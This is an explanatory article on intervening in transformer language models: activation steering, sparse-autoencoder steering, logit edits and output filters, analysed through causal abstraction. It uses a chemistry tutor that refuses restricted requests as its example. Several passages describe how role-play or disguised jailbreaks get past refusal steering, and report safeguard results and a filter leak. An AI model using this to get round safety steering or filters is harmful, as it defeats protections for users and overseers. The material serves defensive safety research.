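# Where to intervene in a transformer: steering its layers or filtering its output

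## The stages of a transformer at which one can intervene

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further, which alters its weights, but they can also leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations. A more selective version works on individual directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to identify. Output filtering checks the text the model produces. The point in the computation at which each method intervenes limits what it can prevent and what else it disturbs.

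The example here is a chemistry tutor that should answer school questions but decline requests for instructions on making restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) drew much the same line for a system at the AI company Anthropic. They permitted high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and prohibited acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

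### One token's path through the layers

The model replaces each token of the user's question with a vector from a lookup table, the token's embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that both blocks read from the stream through a linear projection and add their result back into it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers, the vector at each position has 4,096 numbers.

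Write $h_i^l$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $h_i^0$ the embedding. In the form that Dang and Ngo (2026) give in *Selective Steering*, with the indices shifted to match, one layer computes

$$a_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1}))$$

$$h_i^l = a_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^l))$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters a block. The MLP acts on each position separately. The attention term also uses earlier positions, but not later ones, because its index stops at $i$. Each attention head computes a key and a value from the stream at every position up to $i$, and a query from the stream at $i$ itself. The match between the query and each key determines how much of that position's value the head copies into the stream at $i$.

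After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$. This gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary, the logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

$$o_i = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^L), \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(o_i)$$

A sampling rule picks one token from $p_i$, and the token's characters join the text.

Because the stream is additive, later layers treat a steering vector that a developer adds the same way as a vector that an earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists until a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons delete information by reading a component and writing its negative. An added vector may therefore survive to the end of the stack, or later layers may partly cancel it.

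### The generation loop

Generating the tutor's answer takes many passes through this stack. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt, and each layer stores every position's key and value in the KV cache. In the decoding phase, the model processes one new token per step, and each layer adds that token's key and value to the cache and reads those of earlier positions from it.

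Features from earlier positions can be stored safely because later tokens don't change them. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes that the memory this requires grows linearly with the number of tokens. Some recent models reduce this growth. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 attention layers keep a recurrent state of fixed size instead of a growing list, though this state also carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

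Two channels therefore connect one step to the next. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe attention as the upward channel, through which what a position holds after layer $l$ is available to later positions at layer $l+1$. The only downward channel is the sampled token, which enters the next step as an embedding below the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, one token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, while a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits.

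Fan, Lavril and colleagues had described the same limit in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020), noting that a layer can access only representations from lower layers, even when the model has already computed higher ones for earlier tokens. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues in which this limit caused errors on questions that need two steps of reasoning. Sometimes the model completed the first step so late that too few layers remained for the second. Feeding that result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures.

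### Where each intervention acts

Before any of these stages, an input classifier can check the user's request and reject it, in which case the tutor computes nothing. The classifier has no access to the answer, so it must classify an ambiguous request by its wording.

Activation steering acts inside the stack. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write the basic operation as

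$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The vector usually comes from comparing activations on examples with and without the behaviour; for the tutor it would point towards refusal. A developer also has to decide at which positions to add it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, have one configuration that intervenes on the prompt only and another that continues at every decoding step. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) adds a variant that starts strong and fades as the answer proceeds.

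SAE-targeted steering changes the same stream, but the developer chooses the direction using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a network that rewrites the activations at one site as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. The developer finds features associated with the behaviour and adds, clamps or removes them. For instance, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) shortlists features whose activity differs between two kinds of prompt, then steers each one to measure its effect. Each SAE is trained on activations from one site, so the developer can steer only at layers that have an SAE.

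One can change the logits after the last layer and before sampling. *CARE* (2025) describes one form of this, contrastive decoding, which runs a second model with a deliberately unsafe prompt and subtracts a multiple of its logits from the main model's. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead removes candidate tokens that fail a safety criterion, and explicitly bounds the probability of intervening unnecessarily.

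An output filter reads the generated text and can block, replace or resample it without changing the activations. It can act before the answer is complete. For example, the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues scores the text at every token and stops the output once the score passes a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with its prompt. They also train probes, small linear classifiers that read the guarded model's activations from the middle of the stack. Probes belong with the filters in their effect, because they trigger a closer check or a block on the text.

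### What a change at layer l can reach

If the developer adds the refusal vector once, to the output of layer $l$ at the last position of the prompt, the effect can spread as follows.

| | Layers 1 to $l$ | Layers after $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier positions | No effect | No effect |
| Same position | No effect on their computation | Through the residual stream |
| Later positions | Only through sampled tokens | Through stored keys and values, and through sampled tokens |

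If the developer adds the vector at $l = 15$ in a 32-layer model, layers 1 to 15 have already run at that position, and whatever they added to the stream about the request remains alongside the vector. Layers 16 to 32 compute their keys and values from the altered stream, and later positions attend to these keys and values even if the developer never steers again. Layers 1 to 15 are affected at the next step only if steering changes the output token. If the vector raises the chance of a refusing first word from 10% to 40% but sampling picks the same token as it would have without steering, those layers receive the same input at the next step.

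In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested how much behaviour the stored keys and values can carry. They fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, one of which taught the models to refuse harmless prompts. They then had each original model generate answers using its fine-tuned version's stored keys and values. Refusal and answering in German carried over, but skills such as extracting records into a data format mostly did not. Giving the fine-tuned models the original models' keys and values largely removed the refusals. Most of the shift came from a few positions, chiefly tokens of the system prompt and the chat template, including the last token before the answer. The experiment measured the effects of fine-tuning, and models trained harder relied less on the cache, so the result applies to steering only by analogy. Still, it makes it plausible that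 a tutor's inclination to refuse is largely in place before the first word of the answer.

A change can thus reach a later layer in two ways, through the incoming stream and through the layer's own stored keys and values. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) tested the two separately in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At each of the three layers inspected (27, 37 and 42), replacing the incoming stream changed the attention output more than replacing that layer's stored keys and values. In four selected cases where reusing an old cache had made the model's answer wrong, replacing the attention outputs of layers 36 to 42 restored the correct answer in all four, while replacing those layers' stored keys and values restored it in one. These cases are few and hand-picked, but like the table, they suggest that correcting the later layers' stored keys and values does not undo a change that has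 already passed through many layers.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that this spread can be harmful. Steering at every step adds a new push to the one already carried over from earlier positions, and small changes can compound until the text degrades. They instead edit the stored keys and values once, after prefill, at one position in all layers. On Llama-3.2-3B, an edit meant to induce step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on a science test (ARC-Challenge) from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary activation steering gave 74.2%. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, the edit lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 67.2%. A single edit to the stored keys and values can clearly affect the answer, but it is harder to tell from such scores whether compounding explains the weaker result of ordinary steering.

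Changes to the logits affect much less of the network's computation. They affect no layer at the current position, and they influence the next step only through the sampled token. A filter that replaces a passage and lets the model continue also influences later steps only through the tokens it inserts. A filter that stops the answer changes nothing inside the network.

### Cost, preventive power and side effects

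An intervention adds computation for each token and can also add delay and memory use. Steering adds very little. Adding a vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B takes 4,096 additions per token, while the whole forward pass takes roughly 16 billion operations (by the common rule of two per parameter). A filter that is itself a language model adds far more. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, for example, had an inference overhead of 23.7%.

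Preventive power is the share of the unwanted behaviour that an intervention stops before it has an effect outside the model. The usual measure is the rate of harmful responses, or attack success rate, on a fixed set of attempts. In automated tests, the system of Sharma and colleagues refused over 95% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. The definition includes timing because an intervention can detect the behaviour and still stop it too late. In a trial of an earlier prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the text, and one of them seemed at first to have broken the system.

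Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack their systems, because a fixed set of attacks cannot show what an attacker who adapts will find. They counted the serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries.

Side effects are all other changes in behaviour or capability. For the tutor, the most visible would be over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector unconditionally to a small Qwen model, it refused to name two countries that use the euro. Evaluators measure over-refusal on collections of harmless prompts or on real traffic, where the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

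Loss of capability needs separate tests. Dang and Ngo track perplexity (how uncertain the model is about each next token), repetition in the text, and accuracy on five benchmarks of 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is up to five percentage points, so benchmarks of that size can miss a modest loss. Tuning the strength of the intervention on the test questions can also make the results look better than they are. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) guards against this by choosing the strength under a limit on capability loss, freezing the whole intervention, and then measuring it on held-out data.

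Attack prevention and over-refusal have to be judged together, because a lower detection threshold or a stronger steering vector usually increases both. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares a linear classifier with two larger ones for detecting jailbreaks in the internal states of diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. The larger classifiers let fewer attacks through but also refused more harmless prompts. When the thresholds were reset so that all three refused 15.56% of the harmless prompts, attack success was 3.31% for the linear classifier and 2.84% and 3.01% for the larger two.

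## What causal abstraction says about where an intervention acts

A steering vector that makes the chemistry tutor refuse may or may not act on the part of the network that normally determines whether it refuses. Causal abstraction is a theory for making claims about where an intervention acts precise enough to test. It gives conditions under which a simple causal model, with a few variables that a person can understand, faithfully describes a much larger one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) applies the theory to neural networks and restates many existing methods in its terms, including activation steering and sparse autoencoders.

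### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism $F_X$ for each variable $X$, which computes its value from the values of other variables. If the model has no loops, each input leads to exactly one solution, in which every variable has the value its mechanism computes. A transformer fits this definition. Its variables include the numbers in the residual stream, the attention outputs and the logits, and its mechanisms are the layer equations. This causal model is correct in every detail, but it has thousands of numbers per position and layer, so a person can't understand from it why the tutor refuses.

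An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism $F_X$ with a constant, so $X$ no longer depends on its causes. A soft intervention replaces $F_X$ with another function. Geiger and colleagues add a more general operation, the interventional, in which the new mechanism may depend on the old one. Activation steering is an interventional because it keeps the old mechanism and adds the vector $\alpha v$ to its result.

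A hard intervention on a variable erases any earlier one, whereas adding a steering vector twice moves the activation twice as far. The steered value also still depends on the input. Suppose the tutor refuses when the activation's coordinate along $v$ is above zero, and that this coordinate is $-2$ for one harmless question and $-1$ for another. Adding 1.5 to the coordinate makes the tutor refuse the second question but not the first. Clamping the coordinate to a fixed value comes closer to a hard intervention, because it gives the same result for both questions.

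### A causal chain for the tutor

A simple causal model of the tutor could have three variables besides the prompt $X$. Let $R$ be 1 if the network recognises a request for a restricted chemical, let $D$ be 1 if it decides to refuse, and let $T$ be the text. In the simplest version, $D$ equals $R$, and $T$ is a refusal if $D=1$ and the requested answer otherwise. Setting $R$ to 1 then produces the same text as setting $D$ to 1 for every prompt, so nobody could tell the two interventions apart by reading the output.

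They come apart once $D$ has a cause other than $R$. A jailbreak might leave the request perfectly recognisable and add a role-play that makes the model comply anyway. Let $J$ be 1 if the prompt contains such a device. The mechanisms become

$$R=r(X),\qquad D=R\,(1-J),\qquad T=\begin{cases}\text{refusal} & \text{if } D=1\\ \text{answer to } X & \text{if } D=0\end{cases}$$

An output filter adds one more variable, $O$, at the end of the chain. $O$ is the text that the user receives. It equals $T$ if the filter detects nothing harmful in $T$, and a fixed message otherwise. For an exchange classifier, $O$ also depends on the prompt. The following table shows four requests, assuming that the developer can set $R$ and $D$ exactly and that the filter never misclassifies a text.

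| Request | $R$, $J$, $D$ | No intervention | Set $R=1$ | Set $D=1$ | Filter the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 0, 0, 0 | Answer | Refusal | Refusal | Answer |
| Restricted, openly worded | 1, 0, 1 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Restricted, disguised | 0, 0, 0 | Harmful answer | Refusal | Refusal | Blocked |
| Restricted, with role-play | 1, 1, 0 | Harmful answer | Harmful answer | Refusal | Blocked |

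Setting $R$ does not prevent the role-play from suppressing the refusal, because the mechanism for $D$ still runs afterwards. Setting $D$ skips that mechanism. An early intervention therefore depends on every step between it and the text working as the developer expects. But both settings also make the tutor refuse the harmless question. To avoid this, the developer has to intervene only on some requests, which requires a detector, possibly at a different layer from the steering.

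The filter gets all four rows right only because the table assumes a perfect filter. A real one misses some harmful texts and blocks some harmless ones. In the chain, every route from the prompt to the user passes through the text $T$, so a check placed after $T$ applies however the model came to write it, as long as everything that leaves the model passes through the filter. A tutor that has decided to comply still writes the harmful answer, so the filter has to catch it each time.

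Geiger and colleagues don't discuss output filters, and the chain is an application of their definitions. Those definitions don't rank the layers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory also doesn't specify which interventions a researcher should evaluate. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network contains anything like $R$ or $D$, and at which layers.

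### Testing whether a network follows the chain

To claim that the tutor's network follows the chain, a researcher has to say where each variable is in the network. An alignment map assigns each variable of the simple model its own set of activations. It can leave some activations unassigned. For each variable, it also gives a rule that converts the values of the assigned activations into a value of the variable. For $D$, the rule might be "1 if the coordinate along $v$ is above zero, otherwise 0".

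Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the simple model. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the simple model, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The simple model is an exact description of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

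Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input and record the activations assigned to one variable. They then run it on a base input, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and compare the output with what the simple model predicts for the same swap. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle), (triangle, square) and the source input is (square, triangle), (triangle, triangle). Exactly one pair matches in each, so both outputs are False. If the network has a variable for "the first pair matches", copying its value from source to base should leave neither pair marked as matching and change the output to True. Because neither input produces True on its own, this result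 would be good evidence that the copied activations represent whether the first pair matches.

For the tutor, the role-play request is a useful source because it separates $R$ from $D$. If the base is a harmless question, copying $R$ from the role-play request should make the tutor refuse, since $R$ becomes 1 and the base contains no role-play. Copying $D$ should leave it answering, since $D$ was 0 in the role-play request. An openly worded restricted request would not separate the two, because copying either variable from it would produce a refusal.

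A concept rarely occupies a neat set of neurons, so researchers often rotate the activations into new coordinates and swap only some of these. If the columns of the matrix $Q$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on base and source, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + QQ^\top(h_s-h_b)$$

This replaces the part of $h_b$ in the chosen $k$ dimensions and keeps the rest. Distributed alignment search trains $Q$ until the swaps produce the outputs that the simple model predicts.

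Real networks rarely fit a simple model perfectly, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how close they come. It is the share of swaps on which the network and the simple model give the same output. For one variable $X$ and a set $P$ of base and source pairs, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

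where $X\leftarrow s$ means that the variable, or the part of the network assigned to it, takes its value from the source. The score needs a baseline. Suppose half the tutor's prompts are harmless and half are openly restricted, and a researcher pairs them at random. In half of the pairs $D$ is the same on both sides and the simple model predicts no change. Swapping activations that have nothing to do with refusal would then already score 50%.

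Pîslar and colleagues used IIA to follow a computation through the layers of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. Between those layers, causal models with partial sums fitted to some extent, and the one that summed the first two numbers fitted better than those that summed other pairs. The researchers attribute this to causal attention, which lets GPT-2 use the first number but not the third while it processes the second.

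If the tutor works the same way, $R$ and $D$ exist only in certain ranges of layers. Changing the recognition of the request after the network has finished using it would have as little effect as changing the first number at layer 11. The gradual transition also suggests that these ranges begin and end gradually, and that the best layer for intervening may vary between inputs.

A hypothesis can score highly on IIA and still explain little. In the same experiment, a model in which the network adds all three numbers in one step reached perfect IIA at every layer. This hypothesis is nearly empty, because it requires only that the input affect the output through the chosen part of the stream. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a hypothesis with more internal structure has more ways to be wrong.

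### Mediation and concept erasure

Before looking for separate variables, one can ask how much of an effect passes through a given site at all. Suppose that changing the prompt from $x$ to $x'$ changes an output $Y$, and let $Z$ be some set of activations in between. With $Y(x)$ for the output on $x$, and $Y(x', Z\leftarrow x)$ for the output on $x'$ when $Z$ has the value it takes on $x$, the effects are

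$$\text{total}=Y(x')-Y(x),\qquad \text{indirect}=Y(x')-Y(x',Z\leftarrow x)$$

When the two are equal, $Z$ completely mediates the effect, so restoring $Z$ alone undoes the whole change. Geiger and colleagues show that this follows whenever a chain from input to $Z$ to output, with no arrow that bypasses $Z$, correctly describes the network.

Suppose the tutor refuses a harmless question with probability 0.05 and a restricted one with probability 0.95, so the total effect is 0.90. A developer then runs the restricted question but resets the coordinate along the refusal vector to its value on the harmless question, and the tutor refuses with probability 0.30. The indirect effect through that coordinate is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. This is most of the total effect, but the tutor still refuses with probability 0.30 rather than 0.05, so other routes must carry some of the effect.

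Some cases follow from the architecture alone. The residual stream after layer $l$, taken at all prompt positions together, completely mediates the prompt's effect on the next token, because the later layers receive no other input. The last position alone is not enough, since later layers also attend to the other positions. Even the whole stream completely mediates the effect on only that one token, because when the model computes the following token, layers 1 to $l$ still read their own unaltered keys and values. A single intervention inside the stack therefore leaves paths from the prompt to later tokens that an intervention on the text would block.

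Concept erasure uses a different three-variable model. A researcher removes the information about a concept from an activation, for instance by projecting out a direction, and looks for a specific loss of ability. In this simple model, the output has two causes, the input and a switch that is 1 if the researcher has erased the concept and 0 otherwise. The output is the network's normal one unless the switch is 1 and the input is relevant to the concept, in which case it shows the expected loss. The erasure succeeds if the network behaves this way.

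This model has a variable for the concept's removal but none for the concept itself. Geiger and colleagues say such experiments are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not describe how. If erasing a direction makes the tutor answer requests that are openly restricted, the direction matters for refusal. But in the chain above, forcing either $R$ or $D$ to 0 would have that result. To tell whether a role-play can get around the intervention, a developer needs to know which of the two variables the erasure set to 0.

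### Control without explanation

If interchange interventions show that some activations carry a variable, then a developer can control the model by changing them. Geiger and colleagues stress that controlling the model this way does not show that the activations carry the variable, because steering can set activations to values that no input ever produces.

In an extreme case, the activation has the same value on every input. Suppose the tutor refuses whenever $p+q>1$, where the coordinate $p$ is 0 for harmless questions and 2 for restricted ones, and the coordinate $q$ is always 0. Swapping $q$ between prompts replaces 0 with 0, so it never changes the output. But adding 2 to $q$ makes the tutor refuse everything. The developer can therefore control refusal through $q$, even though $q$ plays no part in how the tutor distinguishes restricted questions from harmless ones.

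Pushing $p$ too far causes a milder version of the problem. An alignment map built from interchange interventions assigns meanings only to activation values that occur on some input. If $p$ normally lies between 0 and 2 and steering moves it to 20, the map assigns no meaning to the result. The tutor may well refuse, but the experiments that identified $p$ provide little evidence about what else will change.

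The theory can still accommodate steering if $\omega$ is defined on steering interventions instead of interchange interventions, so that adding the vector corresponds to setting a variable such as "made to refuse". Such an analysis can show how to control the network, but Geiger and colleagues think it won't reveal how the network reasons. Control may be all the developer wants for prevention, though understanding the network's reasoning matters for predicting what the vector will do on untested prompts, such as a new jailbreak.

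SAE-targeted steering might seem to avoid this problem, since its directions come from activations that real inputs produced. Here the difficulty lies in the translation. A rotation is exactly reversible, so changing coordinates and changing back loses nothing. An SAE consists of an encoder $f_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and a separate decoder $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and training adjusts both to minimise

$$\sum_h \lVert f_{\mathrm{dec}}(f_{\mathrm{enc}}(h))-h\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert f_{\mathrm{enc}}(h)\rVert_1$$

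The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation $h$, the second penalises feature activity to keep the code sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If the reconstruction error were zero, Geiger and colleagues could treat the pair as an exact translation. In practice it never is, so an SAE describes the network only approximately.

When a developer encodes an activation, clamps one feature and decodes the result, the activation changes by the intended amount and also by the reconstruction error. Adding the error back removes the second change, but any information about the request that the error contained then passes to later layers, and the developer has no feature to clamp to control it.

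### How much a good alignment proves

The distributed swap above relies on a rotation, which is a linear map. Geiger and colleagues chose not to assume linearity in their theory, because a network might encode some concepts non-linearly and the assumption would then hide that structure. They treat each proposed way of dividing up the activations as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard fails if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. The paper proves that any network can then match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs lead to different activations at a layer, and that for every possible output, some activation at that layer produces it. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation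 that the researcher attributes to the network. It can recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the remaining layers give that answer.

Their experiments suggest that this happens with maps that researchers can train in practice. On the task with pairs of shapes, non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The maps reached 100% on untrained, randomly initialised models. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

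They found that more powerful maps removed a difference between layers seen in earlier work with linear maps. In that work, the first layer of a network trained on the shapes task was easier to align with the algorithm than later layers. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the map as well as the network.

Alignment maps still carry some information. As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score, so something about the task did become easier to find. The dilemma is that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Developers who can steer only by adding vectors have a practical reason to prefer linear maps. An added vector moves the residual stream along a straight line, so a variable that only a complicated non-linear map can locate is of little use to them. This practical reason does not show that the network encodes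 its concepts linearly.

### Locating a concept and changing it

Even a correct localisation might be a poor guide to where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. At the time, leading methods for rewriting facts changed the MLP weights in early to middle layers, partly because causal tracing, a localisation method, had localised facts to those layers.

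Causal tracing works much like an interchange intervention. The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, so that the model can no longer complete the prompt correctly. For one prompt about the Space Needle, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the undisturbed run back into the noisy one, at one position and a few adjacent layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

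$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Hase and colleagues computed this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact they also used ROME, one of the editing methods, to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

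$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the tracing effect and the rewrite score had a correlation of $-0.13$, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The two should rise together if a fact is best edited where the model stores it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect increased this to 94.8%.

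A ceiling effect may account for part of these percentages, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variance that the layer explains probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, and little variation is left within a layer for tracing to predict. But the ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the finding also held for a second model, a second dataset and a second localisation method. It held with other measures of success too, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it spared related facts.

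Hase and colleagues then tried to restore the connection between tracing and editing success by changing the goal of the edit. One variant erased a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to what a developer wants from prevention. Across all variants and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in editing success. It explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer from a noisy input, an artificial goal that closely copies the tracing procedure.

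They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added. This fits the additive residual stream, where a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh earlier ones or pre-empt later ones. In their view, tracing finds where the model carries a fact during its computation, while editing requires finding where a change would best alter the output, and the two places can differ without either result being wrong. Their experiments concern short factual prompts and permanent weight changes in models that are small by current standards, so they apply to steering a refusal only by analogy.

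Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ask whether producing an intended behaviour by changing a site shows that the behaviour is located there. They started from inference-time intervention, a method for making a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in their model, Alpaca-7B, to distinguish true from false answers. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steers each along the difference between its mean activations on true and false answers.

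The evidence for localisation is weaker than it first looked. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads did much better ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$) on a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But the method uses the same activations to choose heads and to compute steering vectors. If the activations at a head barely separate true from false answers, its steering vector is mostly noise and would work badly even if the head were a good place to intervene.

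Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible intervention at each site. They trained a small update to make the model prefer true answers over false ones, and restricted the update to the chosen heads. This worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as at all heads, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and 5 of these matched the training on all heads. None of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of all heads would work as well, although with only 24 draws the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 42%.

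So a successful intervention at one site is weak evidence that the site is special, since many others may work equally well. The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch say these heads might matter for what the model "knows", but they don't regard the advantage as rigorous evidence of this.

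The site still matters a great deal for a developer who builds steering vectors from mean activations, as most steering methods do. With such vectors, the selected heads were clearly better. Unlike these vectors, the trained interventions had a direction trained for its effect on the answers and a strength that varied with the input. The site matters partly because some sites give a cleaner estimate of the direction, but the place where a direction is easiest to estimate may not be the place where adding it works best. Localisation can suggest candidate layers for the tutor's refusal vector, but to choose among them the developer has to add the vector at each one and measure the effect on the output.

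## How a steering vector's layer determines its effect on the output

To compare layers for the chemistry tutor's refusal vector, a developer has to adjust its coefficient at each layer to keep the additions comparable, because the length of the residual stream vector changes with depth. The layer also determines how much of the network processes the added vector, from nearly all of it at an early layer to only the unembedding after the last layer.

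### The vector and its relative strength

Most developers compute a steering vector as a difference of means. They collect a set $P$ of examples with the behaviour and a set $N$ without it, record the stream $h_j^l$ at layer $l$ on each example $j$, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v^l=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}h_j^l-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}h_j^l$$

During inference, steering replaces $h^l$ with $h^l+\alpha v^l$. To compute $v^l$, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) averages the residual stream over all tokens of 500 generated responses per set, whereas *How Far Can You Steer?* uses only the position that holds the answer. The vector also depends on the examples in each set. If $P$ contains refused requests for restricted chemicals and $N$ contains answered school questions, the vector mixes recognising a restricted request with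 deciding to refuse it, because the sets differ in both.

Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. With $r^l$ for the average length of the unsteered stream,

$$\eta=\frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v^l\rVert}{r^l}$$

In an invented example, a vector of length 8 with $\alpha=1$ has a relative strength of 8% at a layer where the stream has length 100. At a deeper layer where the stream has length 400, the relative strength is 2%, and the developer would need $\alpha=4$ to get back to 8%.

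The ratio matters because every block normalises the stream before using it. In a model with 4,096 numbers per position, a typical normalisation, ignoring learned weights, rescales the stream to length $\sqrt{4096}=64$. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, it contributes a component of length 5.1 to the next block's input in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

A difference of means recomputed at the deeper layer might be longer. If it had length 32, $\alpha=1$ would again give 8%. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activations on harmful and harmless prompts move further apart with depth, so the vector may also lengthen, though less than the stream does. A developer therefore has to measure the lengths of both. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the vector by the length of each activation, which keeps the relative strength equal across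 tokens as well as layers. Norm-preserving rotation also avoids the problem, because it turns the activation without changing its length.

### Growth of the residual stream

The stream usually gets longer with depth because layers add to it. When a layer adds $u$ to $h$, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2+2\,h\cdot u$$

The stream shrinks only if $u$ points sufficiently against $h$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that layer outputs tend to point along the stream, because each layer takes the stream as its input.

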